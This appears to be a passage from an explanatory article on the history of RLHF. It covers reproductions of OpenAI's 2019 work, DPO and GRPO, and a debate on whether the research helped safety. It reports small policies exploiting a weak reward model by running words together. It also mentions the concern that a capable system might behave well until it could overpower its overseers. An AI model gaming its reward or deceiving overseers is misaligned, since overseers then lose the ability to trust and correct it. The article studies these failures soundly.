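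On both style tasks, the new program's learning curves, which track quantities such as the reward model's score during training, were nearly identical to the original program's. This shows that other people can rebuild the procedure and get the same behavior from it. The comparison involved no new human judgments, so it doesn't test whether people prefer the results, and the 2019 win rates still depend on the original labelers.

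Matching the curves required attention to details that papers rarely mention. The most surprising one concerned Adam, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the model's parameters. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of the gradient's usual size plus a small constant, which prevents division by numbers close to zero. OpenAI used TensorFlow, where this constant stays the same throughout training. In PyTorch, which most researchers now use, the constant is effectively much smaller at the start. With Adam's usual settings, it is about 30 times smaller on the first step, so some early updates are much larger.

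The team compared the two versions on the same recorded outputs and rewards:

| Measured early in training | Original (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens that hit PPO's 20% limit | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

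With PyTorch's own version, the policy moved about six times as far, as measured by KL divergence. This made little difference to the smallest GPT-2's final performance, but the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was more sensitive. In one sentiment run, its KL divergence rose to 17.5 nats, although the target was 6.

Huang and his co-authors also suspected a bug in OpenAI's program. The program ran eight parallel processes, each with a different random seed for generating text, but it appeared to shuffle the data with the same seed in all of them. If so, all eight would have worked through the same excerpts in the same order, and each batch would have contained fewer different excerpts than intended.

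### Does the missing copying count against the 2019 result?

The team left summarization out of the reproduction because training was slow and brittle. A run took almost four days and cost just under $3,000, on a machine priced at $31.21 an hour. The reward rose during training, but the model did not become a "smart copier" like the one in the 2019 paper. Its sample outputs suggested that it had overfitted.

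This is only weak evidence against the original result. The 2019 models that copied had 774 million parameters and learned from labels collected during training. The public code supports neither that model size nor collecting labels during training, and OpenAI had tested it only on the small model. Some of the data was also different. OpenAI's offline summarizer probably copied less than the online one, so it isn't clear that the released code should produce a model that copies.

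The 2019 paper supports its own claim about copying with direct evidence. It counts copied sentences and prints summaries next to their sources, so readers can check some of the copying. The failed reproduction counts more against the broader claim that training on human preferences naturally turns summarizers into copiers. The outcome may depend on model size, the labelers, how the labels are collected, or chance in a particular run, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

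Researchers might be able to use the released labels to test whether the labelers preferred copied text, which would be easier than another training run and would not depend on a brittle training process. If enough of the summarization labels are intact, researchers could count how often people chose the output with the most copied sentences, and check whether they still did so among outputs of similar length.

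### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

After the 2019 project, Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. The team's 2020 paper on summarization used more careful labeling and improved the method enough that Christiano thought it was ready for products. Some members then began working under Ryan Lowe to apply it to OpenAI's products, and their work grew into a separate team.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, extended the method in 2022 from single tasks to a wide range of user requests, producing InstructGPT. Wu and Christiano co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 one. In *Post-training*, a lecture for the 2026 Stanford course, Yang describes InstructGPT as scaling the approach up to about 30,000 tasks. Later in 2022, ChatGPT applied the same combination of example answers and human feedback to conversation.

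The later systems are more like the 2019 team's combined model than its copying model, because they train on answers written by people before they train on preferences.

In 2020 Von Werra and others released TRL, an open-source library for fine-tuning from human preferences. In 2024 Huang and four co-authors published Hugging Face's open reproduction of the 2020 summarization work. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

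This is better evidence than the 2023 study's learning curves that the method works outside OpenAI, though the judge was a language model. Much of the 2019 procedure remained, including four passes over each batch, PPO's 20% limit and the penalty applied token by token. The rule that had blocked Gwern's music also remained in a new form, which gave a score of −1 to any summary that lacked a special token marking its end.

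The KL penalty didn't always prevent the smallest models from exploiting the reward model. In two runs with 1 billion parameters, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. Both runs received a higher total reward than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats reduced the reward by only about 4 points, and the policy could evidently gain more than that from the reward model's errors.

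The reward model was probably the weak point. At this size, its choice between two summaries matched GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. The larger reward models matched GPT-3.5's choice 73% and 77% of the time. Gwern's trouble with a reward model that was easy to exploit is therefore less surprising, because the public code was limited to a much smaller network.

### What is still standard in 2026

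| Part of the method | In 2019 | In recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually GPT-2 without training on example outputs | A model already trained on example answers |
| Human label | The best of four outputs | Usually the better of two |
| Source of the reward | A reward model trained on the labels | A reward model, the policy itself (DPO), or an automatic check |
| Limit on drift | KL penalty | KL penalty, or a comparison with the reference model inside DPO |
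| Training algorithm | PPO | PPO, DPO or GRPO |
| Judges | Paid workers | People, sometimes replaced by AI models |

Of the method's parts, the learned reward and the KL penalty have changed least. Yang teaches the same reward formula as the 2019 paper, in different notation. A learned reward is less necessary for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

PPO has fallen further out of favor. Yang's slides describe it as complex because it has to fit a value function, generate new samples throughout training, and use carefully chosen settings. They also cite a comparison in which a much simpler method, best-of-n, also worked well. The model writes several answers, and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This avoids reinforcement learning but still depends on a learned reward.

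DPO removes the separate reward model as well. It takes the earlier expression for the reward in terms of the best policy, β log(π_best / ρ) + β log Z, and puts it into the loss for a comparison of two outputs, with the policy being trained in place of π_best. Both outputs answer the same text, so the term with Z cancels out. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)))

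The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Training can minimize this loss on the collected comparisons without generating new text. Relative to the reference model, the policy learns to raise the probability of preferred outputs more than that of rejected ones.

The two approaches are equivalent in theory, but they performed differently in Hugging Face's 2024 study, which trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order, as its ordinary reward models. DPO's implied reward predicted human choices on new comparisons less accurately than the reward models did at all three model sizes. One suggested reason is that a reward model can change its score easily, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With the study's β of 0.05, the log ratios of two outputs must differ by 44 nats before DPO gives one of them a 90% probability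 of being preferred. For a 50-token summary, that is nearly one nat per token.

Yang says in a lecture that open models now "almost all" use DPO. That is plausible for training on preferences but too broad for reinforcement learning in general. Open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 use GRPO, which Yang presents in the same lecture as an improvement. GRPO doesn't need a value function because it samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

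DPO keeps the 2019 design's human comparisons, fixed reference model and coefficient β. GRPO keeps PPO's limited updates, usually with a KL penalty. Developers have largely stopped asking people to choose among four outputs, and have largely given up trying to go straight from pretraining to training on preferences.

### Did this research help safety or mainly speed up AI?

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on human feedback against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He saw human feedback as the simplest plausible way to align an AI system, but never as a complete solution. People can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower the people overseeing it.

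He argued that researchers had to build the basic method before they could make progress on these harder problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper flaws. More ambitious proposals such as debate also need a model that learns from human judgments. And a working system produces real failures to study, of which the copying summarizers are a modest example.

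His main critic replied that training on human feedback had made AI commercially attractive. The critic considered it the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and brought perhaps $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic also doubted that other companies would soon have done the same work. Among other labs focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, had so far built its own system for this training.

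Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because its underlying model was better than GPT-3, the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and the chatbot was free and easy to talk to. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to training on human feedback. He also expected companies to adopt human feedback once it mattered commercially, whoever had developed it first.

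A few weeks later, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious for its hostile replies. The critic saw it as a test of Christiano's claim, since Microsoft had apparently relied on supervised training and produced something hardly usable. But that account of the training was another participant's guess. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without reinforcement learning did not.

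The two sides' figures, none of them based on measurement, were closer than their arguments suggest. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money seemed more likely than most to fund research aimed directly at that goal. Christiano estimated that all his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by only a few days.

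The critic worried at least as much about who would be racing. Microsoft and Google seemed less careful than the smaller labs, and their involvement could make regulation harder. Another participant replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford costs that smaller competitors can't.

Others objected that training on human feedback hides problems by making a model look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. Some feared that the training makes models more goal-directed and less like neutral predictors of text. He replied that most of the differences they cited also appear after supervised training.

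Later developments give each side some support. The spread of DPO and best-of-n suggests, as Christiano argued, that companies did not depend on the exact 2019 method. But both use learned human preferences, and DPO is derived from the same formula for the best policy, so their success doesn't show that supervised training would have been enough. The 2020 summarization work favors the critic, since preference training clearly improved on supervised training. However, a better summarizer doesn't necessarily make a more successful product.

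Christiano conceded that the timing could have been better. He had expected debate and similar methods to work with much smaller models than they turned out to need, and estimated he was off by a factor of about 100. The team could have worked on other things and left human feedback until the models were ready.

He thought the strongest case against the safety researchers was that they helped train large language models, not that they worked on human feedback. Anthropic's founders say human feedback was a main reason for scaling up GPT-2 and its successors. If they are right, the two are hard to separate, and a fair estimate of the project's effect on AI progress would have to include some of the credit or blame for the larger models.
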